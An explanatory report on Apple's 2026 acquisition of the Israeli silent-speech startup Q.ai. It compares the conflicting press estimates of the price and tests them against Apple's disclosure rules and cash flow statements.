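# The price of Apple's Q.ai deal and its place in Apple's acquisition history

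## What did Apple buy, and what did it disclose?

Q.ai is an Israeli startup that developed machine-learning software for understanding whispered and silently mouthed speech. Apple confirmed on January 29, 2026 that it had bought the company, but did not disclose the price. Press reports put it at about $1.5 billion, about $1.6 billion or close to $2 billion, any of which would make the deal one of Apple's largest acquisitions.

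Apple buys startups fairly often but seldom discusses them. It usually tells reporters that it "buys smaller technology companies from time to time". Fortune (2024) got that answer about DarwinAI, a startup whose staff had moved into Apple's artificial intelligence division before the purchase became public. With Q.ai, Apple named the company, described its work and supplied a statement from a senior executive. 9to5Mac's *Apple acquires secretive Q.ai startup for $2 billion* called such a confirmation exceedingly rare and attributed it to the size of the deal, which is a reasonable guess. Two of Q.ai's investors also published posts celebrating the sale, so Apple could hardly have kept it quiet for long.

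### The company and its technology

Aviad Maizels, Yonatan Wexler and Avi Barliya founded Q.ai in 2022 in Ramat Gan, next to Tel Aviv. Maizels, the chief executive, had already sold Apple the 3D-sensing firm PrimeSense, and he started Q.ai shortly after leaving Apple, according to Calcalist's *Apple acquires secretive Israeli AI startup Q.ai for $1.5 billion*. Wexler, the chief technology officer, specializes in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. UploadVR's *Apple Acquired "Silent Speech" Startup Q.ai* reports that he previously ran research and development at OrCam on a tiny camera that clips onto eyeglasses. Barliya is an AI researcher who had worked on self-driving systems and a lunar spacecraft, according to GV's *Making Technology Disappear*. GV, the venture capital firm formerly called Google Ventures, had backed Q.ai from the start.

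*Apple acquires Israeli audio AI startup Q.ai* (Nellis, Reuters, 2026) reported that Q.ai had 100 employees and that all of them, including the founders, would join Apple. *Apple buys Israeli startup Q.ai* (Globes, 2026) gives the number as "over 100". According to GV, about 30% of the staff went into military service after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and air-raid alarms interrupted the weekly meetings with investors for months.

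Q.ai had no product on the market. It operated in stealth, telling the public almost nothing, and its website had one line about crafting "a new kind of quiet". When the sale became public, Wexler wrote that the team had needed three and a half years to turn a science-fiction concept into a product. *Celebrating Q* (Hamid, 2026), written for the investment firm Kleiner Perkins, quotes that passage. Hamid had evidently seen something work, since he wrote of technology that "absolutely blows your mind", but he also wrote that he could not wait for the world to see it. Both men had money or reputation at stake in the company, so the patents are better evidence for outsiders.

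Those patents concern silent speech interfaces, which the review *Sensing technologies for silent speech interfaces* defines as systems that decode what a person means to say without audible sound. Such systems usually use electrodes on the face or throat to pick up electrical signals from the speech muscles, but Q.ai's founders used light. *Detection of Silent Speech* (Maizels, Barliya and colleagues, 2026), a European patent they applied for in May 2022, describes an ear clip or spectacle frame that holds an optical sensor near the face, typically at least five millimetres from the skin. The device shines laser light on the cheek. Because skin is rough, the reflected light forms a grainy pattern called speckle, which changes when the skin moves even slightly. An array of sensors records the changes and a processor turns them into words, including words mouthed silently. The sensors run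 slowly until they detect movement in the face, then speed up to capture the speech. A microphone can work alongside them, so that the processor can compare the skin's movements with the recorded sound. This is one way the same hardware could also help in noisy places. Patent Leaderboard's *Avi Barliya* lists 12 US patents under his name, one of which covers a wearable that suppresses every sound except the wearer's own voice.

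The patent filings cover much more than speech. *Interpreting Facial Skin Movements From Light Reflections* (Wexler, 2025), a US application by Q (Cue) Ltd., Q.ai's legal name, lists the wearer's identity, emotional state, heart rate and breathing rate among the things a processor might extract from the same tiny movements. Inventors draft patent applications broadly to keep competitors out, and listing a use does not show that it works. In the press, Ynetnews' *The silent breakthrough* credited Q.ai's system with separating speech from background noise "perfectly" but cited no measurement, and it described the underlying technology only as "likely" optical.

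### What Apple said and what it left out

Apple described the startup's work more narrowly than the patents do. It told Reuters that the startup had worked on new applications of machine learning that help devices understand whispered speech and that enhance audio in challenging environments, but it did not mention cameras, lasers or faces.

Johny Srouji, then Apple's senior vice president of hardware technologies, called Q.ai "a remarkable company" and praised it for finding new uses for "imaging and machine learning". The word "imaging" fits the optical method in the patents, and it is the closest Apple came to confirming that it had bought this method. Srouji added that Apple was thrilled to acquire the company "with Aviad at the helm", which suggests that Maizels would continue to lead the team. In April 2026, Apple made Srouji its chief hardware officer, adding hardware engineering to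 his responsibility for hardware technologies (Apple, 2026).

The public learned all this from reporters. The purchase does not appear in Apple's *Company News*, the list of corporate announcements on its website, where the only entry for January 29 is the quarterly results. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Buys Israeli AI Startup That Interprets Facial Movements* (2026) has a time stamp equivalent to 10:14 that morning in California, and Apple had confirmed the deal by then. Apple released the results early that afternoon, and the live coverage in MacRumors' *Apple Reports Record-Setting 1Q 2026 Results* (2026) puts the start of the conference call with stock analysts at about two o'clock.

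That call was the obvious place to ask about the price, but neither Apple's executives nor the analysts mention Q.ai in the transcript that Snell (2026) published in *This is Tim*. The analysts asked about artificial intelligence several times, but their questions were about the cost of memory chips and Apple's new partnership with Google, whose models were to help power the Siri voice assistant. Chief executive Tim Cook told them that Apple was "not releasing the details" of its financial terms with Google. Kevan Parekh, the chief financial officer, went through the company's cash, debt, dividends and share repurchases without mentioning the purchase. This may be partly because the quarter under discussion had ended on December 27, 2025, so a payment made in January would belong to the next one. The purchase may also have been too small to bring up, since Apple had just reported quarterly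 revenue of $143.8 billion and held $145 billion in cash and marketable securities.

Apple did not disclose the price or any other term of the deal, including whether it paid in cash, shares or both, and whether part of the payment would come later. It also did not say how it planned to use the technology. Journalists suggested AirPods, the Vision Pro headset, Siri and the smart glasses that Apple was reportedly developing. AppleInsider reported that Apple had earlier sought its own patent on earphones and other wearables that use a beam of light to read lip and skin movements. The filing is evidence that Apple was already interested in the problem, but not of which device, if any, will use Q.ai's technology.

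It was also unclear on January 29 whether Apple already owned the company, though this drew less notice. Nellis wrote that Apple "has acquired" Q.ai, Calcalist that it "is acquiring" the company, and Globes that the founders would join Apple "on completion of the deal". The difference matters because a buyer normally pays most of the price on the day ownership passes, and that date determines which quarter's accounts should include the payment.

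### What a "price" can mean

An acquisition involves several payments, made at different times and for different reasons, and more than one of them can be mistaken for the price. This report uses four terms to distinguish them.

The *headline price* is the single figure the press reports for a deal. No accounting rule governs it, and it may include money the buyer will pay years later or only if certain conditions are met.

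In the accounts, the *consideration* is what the buyer gives the owners in exchange for the company, whether in cash, shares or later payments. Under the American standard, which Deloitte reproduces in *6.2 Assessing Whether a Transaction Is Separate From the Business Combination*, the buyer counts only what it transfers for the company itself and separates out anything that belongs to another arrangement between the parties. Later payments to the owners do count, and they come in two kinds. Costa Arnau (2026), in *Understanding purchase price mechanisms*, distinguishes deferred consideration, which the buyer owes whatever happens, from an earn-out, which it owes only if the business meets agreed targets after the sale. The buyer records a conditional payment at its fair value, according to Deloitte's *2.6 Contingent Consideration in a Business Combination*. This is roughly what the promise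 is worth given the chance that the buyer will have to pay, and it can be much less than the maximum payment.

*Cash paid at closing* is the money the buyer pays on the day ownership passes. It is less than the consideration if the buyer pays partly in shares or pays some of the money later.

*Retention pay* is cash or shares that founders and staff receive only if they stay with the buyer for an agreed time. Accountants treat it as wages because anyone who leaves early loses it, though recipients may think of it as part of what they got for their company. *Consideration or Compensation?*, by the accounting firm Crowe, gives an example in which sellers who also work for the company lose their share of a later payment if they quit within 18 months. Crowe considers that forfeiture persuasive evidence that the payment is compensation for work. Such pay is recorded as a staff cost after the deal,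 not as part of the purchase price.

These figures can differ widely, as a hypothetical deal shows. Suppose a large company buys a startup. It pays the owners $600 million in cash at closing and owes them an unconditional $100 million in cash a year later. It also promises the founders and staff $300 million in its own shares if they stay for four years. These numbers are invented and are not an estimate of the Q.ai deal's terms.

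| Part of the invented deal | Widest headline price | Consideration | Cash paid at closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash to the owners on the day of closing | $600 million | $600 million | $600 million |
| Fixed cash payment to the owners a year later | $100 million | $100 million | none |
| Shares for founders and staff who stay four years | $300 million | none | none |
| Total | $1 billion | $700 million | $600 million |

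A founder might tell a reporter that a startup sold for $1 billion, counting everything the buyer promised, while the buyer's accountant puts the price at $700 million under accounting rules (ignoring a year's interest on the later payment). Both figures are correct. But the buyer's cash flow for that quarter will show only $600 million for the purchase, so a reader who expects to find $1 billion there may wrongly conclude that the founder exaggerated.

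Small changes in the contract would change these figures again. If the $100 million depended on the startup's technology passing a test, with even odds of success, its fair value would drop to about $50 million and the consideration would fall to $650 million, though the founder could still describe the deal as worth up to $1 billion. If instead the owners all worked at the startup and would forfeit the later payment by resigning, that money would count as pay under the reasoning in Crowe's example, and the consideration would fall to the $600 million handed over at closing.

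The startup's cash and debts can also change the figure. ICAEW's *Completion Mechanisms* (2016), a guideline from the English accountants' institute, warns that the final sum paid to the owners often differs substantially from the headline price the parties first agreed. That price commonly assumes the business has no debts and no cash. A startup with unspent investor money may therefore bring its owners somewhat more than the headline price, and one with debts somewhat less.

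Q.ai's whole staff was to move to Apple, and Srouji emphasized in his statement that Maizels would stay in charge. Apple therefore had good reason to offer retention pay, possibly a lot of it, but neither company disclosed on January 29 whether it had offered any.

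## Where do the figures of $1.5 billion, $1.6 billion and nearly $2 billion come from?

Three news outlets published the figures on January 29, 2026, the day Apple confirmed the purchase. The Financial Times put the price at nearly $2 billion, Reuters at about $1.6 billion, and the Israeli business daily Calcalist at an estimated $1.5 billion. None named a source for its figure.

### The original reports

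The Financial Times was probably the first to report a valuation. Its article *Apple buys Israeli start-up Q.AI for close to $2bn* (2026) attributed the figure to "people familiar with the terms", meaning at least two people who knew, or claimed to know, what was in the contract. They could have been on either side of the deal. Apple's negotiators knew the price, as did Q.ai's directors, larger investors and lawyers, and sellers have some reason to prefer a big number. The sources also may not have been independent of each other, since they could have read the same document.

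The article on Bloomberg Law, time-stamped 10:14 a.m. California time, cites the Financial Times figure and gives no price of its own. Unless Bloomberg added that line later, the Financial Times had published its figure by then.

Reuters changed its story during the day. MacTech's *Apple scoops up Israel company working on AI for audio* (2026), a summary of the Reuters report, mentions no price, so the first version may not have had one. In another early version, Nellis gave only the Financial Times figure. In the later text, Nellis replaced it with a new one, writing that the deal valued Q.ai at "about $1.6 billion, according to a source familiar with the matter". This figure comes from one person, and "the matter" is vaguer than "the terms". A broadcaster's copy of the later text is stamped 11:06 a.m., but the stamp has no time zone and may belong to the first version, so it does not establish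 when Reuters added its own figure.

The early version also contains a mistake. Copies on two websites describe the Financial Times number as "a figure Reuters could independently verify", almost certainly leaving out the word "not" after "could". The payments news site PYMNTS, summarizing the story that day, wrote that Reuters could not confirm the figure, and Reuters is unlikely to have replaced a number it had just verified. Both copies have the same error, so Reuters probably made it. Anyone who finds one of them could easily conclude that Reuters had confirmed the $2 billion figure, when it went on to publish a lower one.

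Reuters's decision to replace the larger figure is a point in favor of $1.6 billion. Reuters could have kept the larger figure and attributed it to a respectable newspaper, but it found its own source and trusted that person enough to change the number. Still, the $1.6 billion figure comes from only one anonymous source, while the larger figure comes from at least two.

Calcalist's figure has the weakest support. Its reporter Omer Kabir wrote that "the purchase price is estimated at $1.5 billion" without saying who estimated it. The estimate could have come from someone close to the deal, a banker making a guess, or the newsroom itself. Ynetnews, which is in the same media group, published much of the same text without a price in *Apple acquires Israeli AI startup q.ai in second deal with PrimeSense founder*, so Calcalist may have added the estimate late.

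Kabir's article also shares a sentence about PrimeSense, word for word, with the Reuters story, so Calcalist probably had some version of that story. If it had the final version, the $1.5 billion could be Reuters' number rounded down. If it had an earlier one, Calcalist had its own reason for giving a figure well below the Financial Times'. We can't tell which from the order of publication, because an index of recent articles on CTech, Calcalist's English-language site, gives only a date for Kabir's piece, January 29, which ended in Israel at 2 p.m. California time.

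Calcalist repeated its estimate on January 29 in CTech's *We sped research that should have taken 20 years*, but loosened it the next day. CTech's *What made Q.ai worth $1.5 billion to Apple* kept $1.5 billion in the headline but put the deal at "between $1.5 billion and $2 billion" in the text. In CTech's *Why Apple paid billions for a company with no revenue*, also from January 30, Meir Orbach widened the range to "between $1 billion and $2 billion". A newsroom with a well-placed source would not normally lower its minimum by a third overnight, so the ranges look more like an attempt to accommodate figures reported elsewhere.

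### What Q.ai's investors said about its size

Two investors commented on the size of the deal under their own names, but neither gave a price. In the post for GV, Tom Hulme called it "Apple's second-largest acquisition in its history". Eden Shochat, a partner at the Israeli venture capital firm Aleph who sat on Q.ai's board, wrote that Apple "has only made one larger acquisition". Globes' *Q.ai*, an account of the sale, quotes his description of joining a video call with the other directors at 2:24 in the morning as the deal came together.

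Both firms were selling their shares, so both men were in a good position to know what Apple was paying. They also had an interest in making the sale sound impressive. But Apple and the other shareholders knew the price too, so a false ranking in writing could have embarrassed the two men.

If Q.ai is Apple's second-largest acquisition, as GV said, its price was between $1 billion and $3 billion. Apple's largest known acquisition is Beats, at $3 billion, and the next largest before Q.ai was Intel's smartphone modem business, at $1 billion. GV's statement therefore supports the press reports in general, but it fits $1.5 billion, $1.6 billion and nearly $2 billion equally well, and would also fit $1.1 billion.

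Even the lower limit depends on assumptions. Hulme and Shochat could have known Q.ai's exact price, but they probably knew the prices of Apple's other purchases only from the press. The limit would also be lower if they were counting only whole companies, because Apple bought only part of Intel. Neither man said whether he was comparing the consideration alone or everything Apple had promised, including any retention pay.

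The Financial Times quoted GV's claim and gave GV's blog post as its only source. Globes, reporting on the Financial Times story that evening, attributed the same claim to "the newspaper's sources". A reader of both articles might therefore think that anonymous sources had confirmed the ranking separately from GV.

### How the figures changed in repetition

The Financial Times wrote "close to $2bn", but many of the outlets that repeated the figure dropped "close to", sometimes in only part of an article. Engadget's *Apple acquires Q.ai for a reported $2 billion* has the round number in its headline and "nearly $2 billion" in its text. Globes credited the Financial Times and wrote that the deal was "estimated to be worth $2 billion". *Apple’s $2 billion Q.ai acquisition hints at AI-powered, voice-free device control*, from the market research firm EMARKETER, gives a valuation of $2 billion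 "per The Financial Times", with no qualifier. Nobody who spoke to the Financial Times is known to have given an exact figure, but a widely used online table of Apple's acquisitions now lists the value as $2,000,000,000, with the same sum adjusted for inflation in a second column.

Some reports also dropped the qualifications from Reuters' figure. Bowden (2026), in *Apple Integrates AI Audio Tech With $1.6B Q.ai Acquisition*, changed "about $1.6 billion" to "a $1.6 billion acquisition". Liang and Hsiao, in *Apple deepens AI-hardware integration with Q.ai acquisition*, gave both the $1.6 billion and the nearly $2 billion figures, but attributed the first to "sources" when Reuters had cited only one. This makes the evidence for $1.6 billion look as broad as the evidence for nearly $2 billion. Music Business Worldwide's *Apple acquires AI audio startup Q.ai said to be worth nearly $2bn* also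 gave both figures, but distinguished Reuters' single source from the Financial Times' several sources and noted that GV had disclosed no amount.

Fewer sources repeated Calcalist's unattributed estimate of $1.5 billion. One was the computer science faculty at the Technion, the university in Haifa where Maizels studied. Three days after the estimate appeared, the faculty's *Warm Congratulations to Aviad Maysles, a Graduate of the Faculty* (2026) stated as fact that Apple had acquired the startup "for about $1.5 billion".

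The figure of nearly $2 billion has lasted best. MacRumors' *Apple Made Its Second-Biggest Acquisition Ever This Year*, a retrospective from later in 2026, cites only the Financial Times' figure and omits Reuters' lower one. It probably helped that Bloomberg and Reuters both repeated the higher figure before Reuters had its own, and that copies of the early Reuters story stayed online. A count of articles would therefore heavily favor $2 billion, but nearly all of those articles rely on the same few people who spoke to the Financial Times.

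### Later reports from Israel

Globes published two follow-ups on the deal within a week, but the first adds no independent evidence on the price. *Q.ai founders, employees share $1b from Apple exit*, from January 30, reported that the founders and employees would divide some $1 billion and that three venture capital funds would receive $100 million to $150 million each. Globes took the overall price from the Financial Times and the ownership data from PitchBook, a commercial database of private companies. According to PitchBook, investors had bought 45.8% of Q.ai in its 2023 funding round. That would leave 54.2% for everyone else, or about $1.08 billion at a price of $2 billion. Globes did not publish its calculation, but this result matches its figure of "some $1 billion". At Reuters' price, the same share would be about $870 million.

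The amounts in the article do not add up to $2 billion, however. The $1 billion and the three funds' shares make $1.3 billion to $1.45 billion, and Globes expected the smaller investors it named to get only "tens of millions of dollars each". The shortfall more likely comes from patchy data than from a lower price of $1.5 billion or $1.6 billion. If investors owned 45.8% of a company worth nearly $2 billion, they should have received around $900 million between them, far more than Globes reported. The article also counts 270 employees, while the Reuters report gives 100.

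In its second follow-up, on February 2, Globes put the price at "close to $2 billion" and wrote that Q.ai's founders, staff and backers would share it. Globes gave no source for the amount, and its wording matches the Financial Times's. The article also said that Q.ai had hired an investment house to look for a buyer. People there would also have known the price and could have talked to reporters.

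Israel Desks' *Apple acquires Israeli startup Q.ai, valued at appx USD1.6b*, a notice for the Israeli legal market, is harder to judge. It names Meitar as the law firm that advised Q.ai on the sale. Law firms often supply such notices, and Meitar would have known the terms. If the firm supplied or approved the number, it would be valuable support for Reuters. But the notice does not attribute the valuation to Meitar, and its writer could have copied a figure that was already public.

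### What could reconcile the figures

Rounding could easily explain the difference between the two lower figures. One reporter might round a price of $1.55 billion to "about $1.6 billion" and another to roughly $1.5 billion, and Calcalist called its number an estimate. Rounding explains the higher figure less well, because $1.6 billion is a fifth short of $2 billion and few financial journalists would call that "close". If the Financial Times meant something like $1.9 billion, a gap of about $300 million remains unexplained.

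Q.ai's cash could explain only a small part of the gap, if some figures measured what the business was worth and others what its owners received, including for the cash. Reuters and the Financial Times both wrote that the deal "valued" Q.ai at a certain amount, and neither explained whether that included the cash in its bank account. Calcalist reported that Q.ai had raised $24.5 million in January 2023, while later estimates in Globes and CTech put its total funding at about $100 million. Even if Q.ai had spent none of that $100 million, it would cover only a third of the gap.

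Retention pay could explain the whole difference between the Reuters and Financial Times figures. Reuters' source might have given the price of the company alone, while the Financial Times' sources included what Apple promised employees for staying. Spread over 100 employees, $300 million averages $3 million each, presumably with much more for the founders. That amount is large but plausible in a deal where Apple wanted the team as well as the technology. However, none of the reports mentions retention pay. Globes' remark that employees would share in the $2 billion does not establish it either, because employees who owned Q.ai shares would receive part of the purchase price anyway.

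Deferred or conditional payments could also have led to different figures. Apple was buying unfinished technology from a company with no sales, so it might well have wanted to withhold some money until the system worked in a product. One source could then have counted only the fixed amount and another the maximum. No newsroom reported such a condition, so this too is only a possibility.

The figures may also differ because one of them is wrong. A source may have remembered an early offer, rounded up or heard the number second-hand. The Financial Times has the stronger sourcing in that it cites several people who reportedly knew the terms, but it also counts in Reuters' favour that it published a different number after seeing the first one. Calcalist's estimate adds little to either. If retention pay or later payments explain the gap, Apple's cash payment for the company should be well below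 $2 billion, which its cash flow statement can help to test.

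## What do Apple's own accounts show about the price?

Apple's accounts show an unusual outflow of cash in the quarter in which it confirmed the Q.ai purchase, but they do not give the price. A net $1.43 billion left through the "Other" investing line of the cash flow statement that quarter, compared with $32 million in the same quarter a year earlier. If Q.ai explains the increase, Apple probably paid between $0.8 billion and $1.4 billion in cash when the deal closed. The full price could have been higher, because that line leaves out several kinds of payment.

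### Why Apple could keep the price private

American companies use Form 8-K, a short notice to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to report important events between their regular results. Item 2.01 covers only significant completed acquisitions. Deloitte's *C.5 SEC Reporting Considerations Related to Asset Acquisitions* quotes the test for a purchase of assets that do not amount to a business. The buyer must file within four business days of completion if the price, or the book value of the assets, exceeds 10% of the buyer's total assets.

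Apple's last balance sheet before the deal, in its *Form 10-Q* (quarterly report) for the period ended December 27, 2025, lists total assets of $379.3 billion, so the threshold was about $37.9 billion. A price of $2 billion would be 0.5% of Apple's assets. Apple could have paid almost nineteen times as much without having to report the deal under this test.

Q.ai had staff and technology but no sales, so it may or may not have counted as a business under the SEC's definition. If it did, the threshold for filing would be even harder to reach. The law firm Proskauer's *The SEC Makes Sweeping Changes to the M&A Financial Statement and Pro Forma Requirements* explains that acquiring a business is significant if it exceeds 20% on any of three tests, based on the buyer's investment, the target's income and the target's assets. The investment test used to compare the price with the buyer's total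 assets, but since the SEC amended it in 2020 it has generally used the buyer's stock market value. Apple was worth roughly $3.8 trillion in January 2026, so the threshold on that test would be about $760 billion. Q.ai's income and assets were tiny next to Apple's.

A different part of the form, Item 1.01, can require a company to report a deal as soon as it signs the contract. According to SEC guidance, this applies to a material agreement outside the ordinary course of business. "Material" means large enough, relative to the company, to matter to an investor. Deciding this takes judgment because there is no fixed percentage. The 8-K that Apple (2026) filed on January 29, the day it confirmed the purchase, covers its quarterly results.

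Apple would have had to disclose much more if the deal had been material. Topic 805, the American standard on business combinations, exempts immaterial items but otherwise requires the buyer to name the company it bought, give the date, describe any conditional payments, and state the fair value of what it paid, broken down into cash, shares and other forms of payment. If several purchases are immaterial individually but material together, the buyer must give combined figures.

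Apple evidently decided that Q.ai was immaterial. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter ended March 28 names neither Q.ai nor any other business acquisition. The notes to the accounts in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter ended June 27 do not cover an acquisition either. Apple's November 2 press release on its full fiscal year results (Apple, 2026) also does not mention the startup.

Apple could plausibly have reached that decision. Its operations generated $82.6 billion in cash in the six months to March 28, or roughly $2 billion every four and a half days. Between December 28 and January 31 it spent about $10.6 billion buying back its own shares, more than five times the highest reported price for Q.ai. Apple could have stayed silent whether the price was $1.5 billion, $1.6 billion or $2 billion, so we can't tell from its silence which figure is right.

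European law gives regulators more information about acquisitions than it gives the public. The Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", the largest online platforms. According to the European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal*, the Commission designated Apple a gatekeeper in September 2023, and gatekeepers submit information on acquisitions under Article 14 of the Act. The article applies to planned purchases of companies that provide digital services or enable data collection, and the gatekeeper must tell the Commission the deal's value or an estimate of it.

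The Commission must publish a list of these acquisitions every year, but the Act does not require it to include their values, and it must protect business secrets. Apple may therefore have given the Commission a figure for Q.ai that the public will never see. An entry on the list would confirm the purchase but not the price.

### The outflow in the March 2026 quarter

Cash spent on buying a company normally appears under investing activities in the buyer's cash flow statement. Apple listed business acquisitions separately there through fiscal 2022. The statement now has separate lines for marketable securities and for property, plant and equipment, and groups all other investing payments and receipts under "Other", which should include any cash paid for Q.ai.

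Apple reports these figures as running totals from the start of its fiscal year, so its report for the March quarter covers six months. Subtracting the December quarter's $154 million from the six-month total of $1,584 million leaves $1,430 million for the March quarter alone. The same method gives the figures for the other quarters.

| Quarter ended | Net "Other" outflow since the fiscal year began | Net outflow in the quarter |
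|---|---|---|
| December 28, 2024 | $603 million | $603 million |
| March 29, 2025 | $635 million | $32 million |
| June 28, 2025 | $975 million | $340 million |
| December 27, 2025 | $154 million | $154 million |
| March 28, 2026 | $1,584 million | $1,430 million |
| June 27, 2026 | $1,780 million | $196 million |

The outflow in the March 2026 quarter was more than twice the next largest in the table and larger than the other five combined ($1,325 million). Apple confirmed the purchase about a month into that quarter, and the outflow returned to an ordinary level the next quarter. This timing suggests that Apple took ownership before March 28, which the January press reports had left unclear. If Apple had closed the deal in the spring and paid cash, the large outflow should have appeared in the June quarter.

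Apple has never linked the $1,430 million to Q.ai, and the estimates here are arithmetic on its published figures. The other five quarters give a rough idea of the line without a large acquisition, ranging from $32 million to $603 million and averaging $265 million. Subtracting that average from $1,430 million leaves about $1.2 billion unexplained. Subtracting the largest and smallest of the five instead gives a range of about $0.8 billion to $1.4 billion.

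Q.ai is the obvious explanation for most of this money because it is Apple's only known purchase of that size in the quarter. But five quarters are a small sample, and their outflows vary so much that there is hardly a normal level to subtract. Apple also does not say what the line includes. It could include purchases of other startups or stakes in private companies, and if any of those were unusually large, Q.ai cost less than calculated.

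The payment for Q.ai could also have exceeded $1,430 million, because the line is a net figure. If Apple had sold a stake in another company for $200 million during the quarter, for example, the line would understate its spending by $200 million.

Q.ai's own cash has a similar but smaller effect, because a buyer normally subtracts the acquired company's cash from the price it reports. If Apple paid $1.3 billion for a startup with $50 million in the bank, its cash flow statement would show $1.25 billion. Later press estimates put Q.ai's total funding at about $100 million, and it had been paying staff for more than three years, so this adjustment is probably well below $100 million.

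### How the press figures compare

All three press figures exceed the $1,430 million, though the lowest is close to it. The table below shows how much of each price would have to be missing from the line. The middle column assumes that everything else in the line added up to zero, and the last column assumes that it added up to $265 million of net spending, Apple's average. Both columns ignore Q.ai's cash.

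| Reported price | Missing if Q.ai was the whole outflow | Missing if other items took $265 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | $70 million (5% of the price) | $335 million (22%) |
| $1.6 billion | $170 million (11%) | $435 million (27%) |
| $2 billion | $570 million (29%) | $835 million (42%) |

Calcalist's estimate of $1.5 billion is $70 million more than the total on this line. Q.ai's own cash or rounding could explain the gap if the line included almost nothing else. That is possible, since the outflow was only $32 million in the March quarter of 2025, but it was at least $154 million in each of the other four quarters. If its other spending was average, Apple would have had to pay more than a fifth of the $1.5 billion in some other way or at some other time.

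Reuters' figure of about $1.6 billion takes a little more explaining, because Q.ai's cash could not cover the whole $170 million gap even if the startup had never spent any of its funding. For that figure to be right, Apple must also have held back part of the price or received money from something else included in the same line of its accounts. Buyers commonly hold back part of a price for a year or more in case problems emerge, so a gap of this size would not be unusual.

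The Financial Times wrote "close to $2bn", so $1.9 billion may be a fairer test than $2 billion. That still leaves $470 million unaccounted for on the more generous assumption and $735 million on the other. Apple almost certainly did not pay $1.9 billion in cash at closing. That would have required several hundred million dollars of net receipts from everything else in the line, and the line as a whole did not bring in money in any of the six quarters. The reported figure can be right only if it includes amounts that Apple paid later, paid in shares or promised to employees for staying.

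The Reuters and Financial Times figures could both be correct, as a hypothetical example shows. If Apple paid $1.35 billion in cash at closing, owed the owners another $250 million, and promised the staff $300 million in shares if they stayed, the consideration would be $1.6 billion and the broadest headline price, which includes the shares, would be $1.9 billion. Only $80 million of other net spending would then bring the cash flow figure to $1,430 million. Nothing in the filings shows that Apple agreed to such terms, and many other combinations would fit equally well.

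### Where the rest of the price could be

Shares are the easiest of these possibilities to check, and Apple probably did not use many. Apple recorded $878 million of newly issued common stock in the March 2026 quarter, $53 million more than the $825 million it issued in the same quarter of 2025. It issued none in the December or June quarters of either fiscal year, which fits a regular sale of shares to employees. If Apple had given Q.ai's owners $500 million in new shares, its other share issues would have had to fall by more than half from the year before, to $378 million.

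The filing's section on unregistered sales of equity also indicates that Apple most likely paid Q.ai's owners in cash, apart from any small amount of stock. Companies normally use this section to report shares they have issued privately, for example to the owners of a startup, but Apple's entry for the quarter lists only the shares it bought back.

Later payments are harder to find. If Apple still owed the owners money on March 28, it would have recorded the debt among its other liabilities, which totaled more than $113 billion, so a few hundred million dollars would not stand out. When a buyer pays such a debt more than about three months after closing, the payment generally counts as a financing activity, up to the amount the buyer first recorded. Apple's cash flow statement also has an "Other" line for financing, which showed a net outflow of $88 million in the March quarter and $58 million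 in the June quarter, so Apple had probably not made a large late payment by June 27. A payment due a year or more after closing would not have appeared yet.

Retention pay could be large without being visible in Apple's accounts. Apple usually pays its employees partly in restricted stock units, which turn into shares only if the employee stays. In the six months to March 28, it granted about 66 million of these units, worth $16.9 billion at the time. If retention awards made up the whole $570 million missing from a $2 billion price, they would be about 3% of the $16.9 billion.

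The cost would be just as hard to see in Apple's profits. Spread evenly over four years, $570 million is about $36 million a quarter, while Apple spent $11.4 billion on research and development in the March quarter. Cash retention pay would also be hard to see, since it would normally fall under operating activities with the rest of the payroll. The accounts are therefore consistent with either a very generous retention package or none.

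### Why the jump in intangible assets is a false clue

Apple's intangible assets rose by about $12.5 billion in the six months that include the Q.ai purchase, and Apple does not explain why. Intangible assets are things that have value but no physical form, such as patents, licences and rights. Apple's balance sheet listed $13.3 billion of them on September 27, 2025, and $25.8 billion on March 28, 2026. Both figures are after subtracting amortization, the gradual writing down of the assets' cost.

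Q.ai can account for only a small part of this increase, which is more than six times the highest reported price. The increase is also far larger than the $1,584 million outflow in the "Other" investing line over the same six months, so Apple cannot have paid for most of these assets through that line unless it also had enormous receipts there.

Much of the increase also seems to have come before the purchase. In its December balance sheet, Apple still combined long-term intangible assets with other long-term assets. That combined total rose by $9.4 billion in the December quarter and another $5.6 billion in the March quarter, so nearly two-thirds of the rise had happened a month before Apple confirmed the purchase. The total includes other assets, so it does not show exactly when intangible assets rose, but it makes a single large purchase in January an unlikely cause.

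Long-term licences are a better explanation. Apple's other long-term liabilities rose by $14 billion over the same six months, as one would expect if it had acquired rights that it will pay for over several years. Apple does make deals of this type, since its commitments to future purchases include distribution rights and licensed intellectual property and content. The explanation is still an inference, because Apple does not connect the assets with the liabilities.

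The $25.8 billion probably includes some of Q.ai's technology, but even an exact figure for that technology would not give the price. A company that buys a business first assigns part of the price to assets it can identify, such as patents and software. The rest is goodwill, which covers things like the expected benefits of combining the two companies and the value of a skilled team. For a startup with unfinished technology and about 100 specialists, goodwill could be a large share of the price. Apple's balance sheet has no separate line for goodwill.

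Apple's research spending also rose 34% from the March quarter of 2025 to the March quarter of 2026, which Apple attributed mainly to infrastructure and staff. The quarterly figures show no obvious sign of a one-time charge for Q.ai. If Apple had recorded the deal as a purchase of assets rather than a business, it would have had to charge the cost of any unfinished technology with no alternative use to research expenses immediately. That could have added more than $1 billion in a single quarter and should have produced a spike followed by a fall. Instead, research spending rose from $10.9 billion in the December quarter to $11.4 billion in the March quarter and $11.7 billion in the June quarter.

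## Who sold Q.ai, and what did the price amount to?

Q.ai belonged to its three founders, its employees and venture investors. No investor is known to have published its stake or its return, so the figures for both are press estimates. At the reported prices, 10% of the company was worth $150 million to $200 million, and the total came to $15 million to $20 million for each of its roughly 100 employees.

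### The investors

In the Reuters report, Nellis named five backers: GV, Kleiner Perkins, Spark Capital, Matter Venture Partners and Exor. The list omits Aleph, one of the first investors. According to Eden Shochat, quoted in Globes, his friend Maizels had avoided pitching to him for fear of letting him down, but Aleph found the company when Shochat's colleagues noticed it in the official registry. Shochat then saw a "messy" prototype and asked a signal-processing specialist whether the design could work before Aleph invested.

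GV, the venture arm of Google's parent company, Alphabet, led the seed round with Aleph in 2022 and invested again in the next round, the Series A, in 2023. Shochat wrote that Maizels chose GV after talking to three leading firms at the same time. In its post, GV praised the team and the size of the deal but did not disclose its stake or return. CTech also lists Gradient Ventures, Google's fund for AI startups, as an investor, so some of Apple's money probably went to one of its main competitors.

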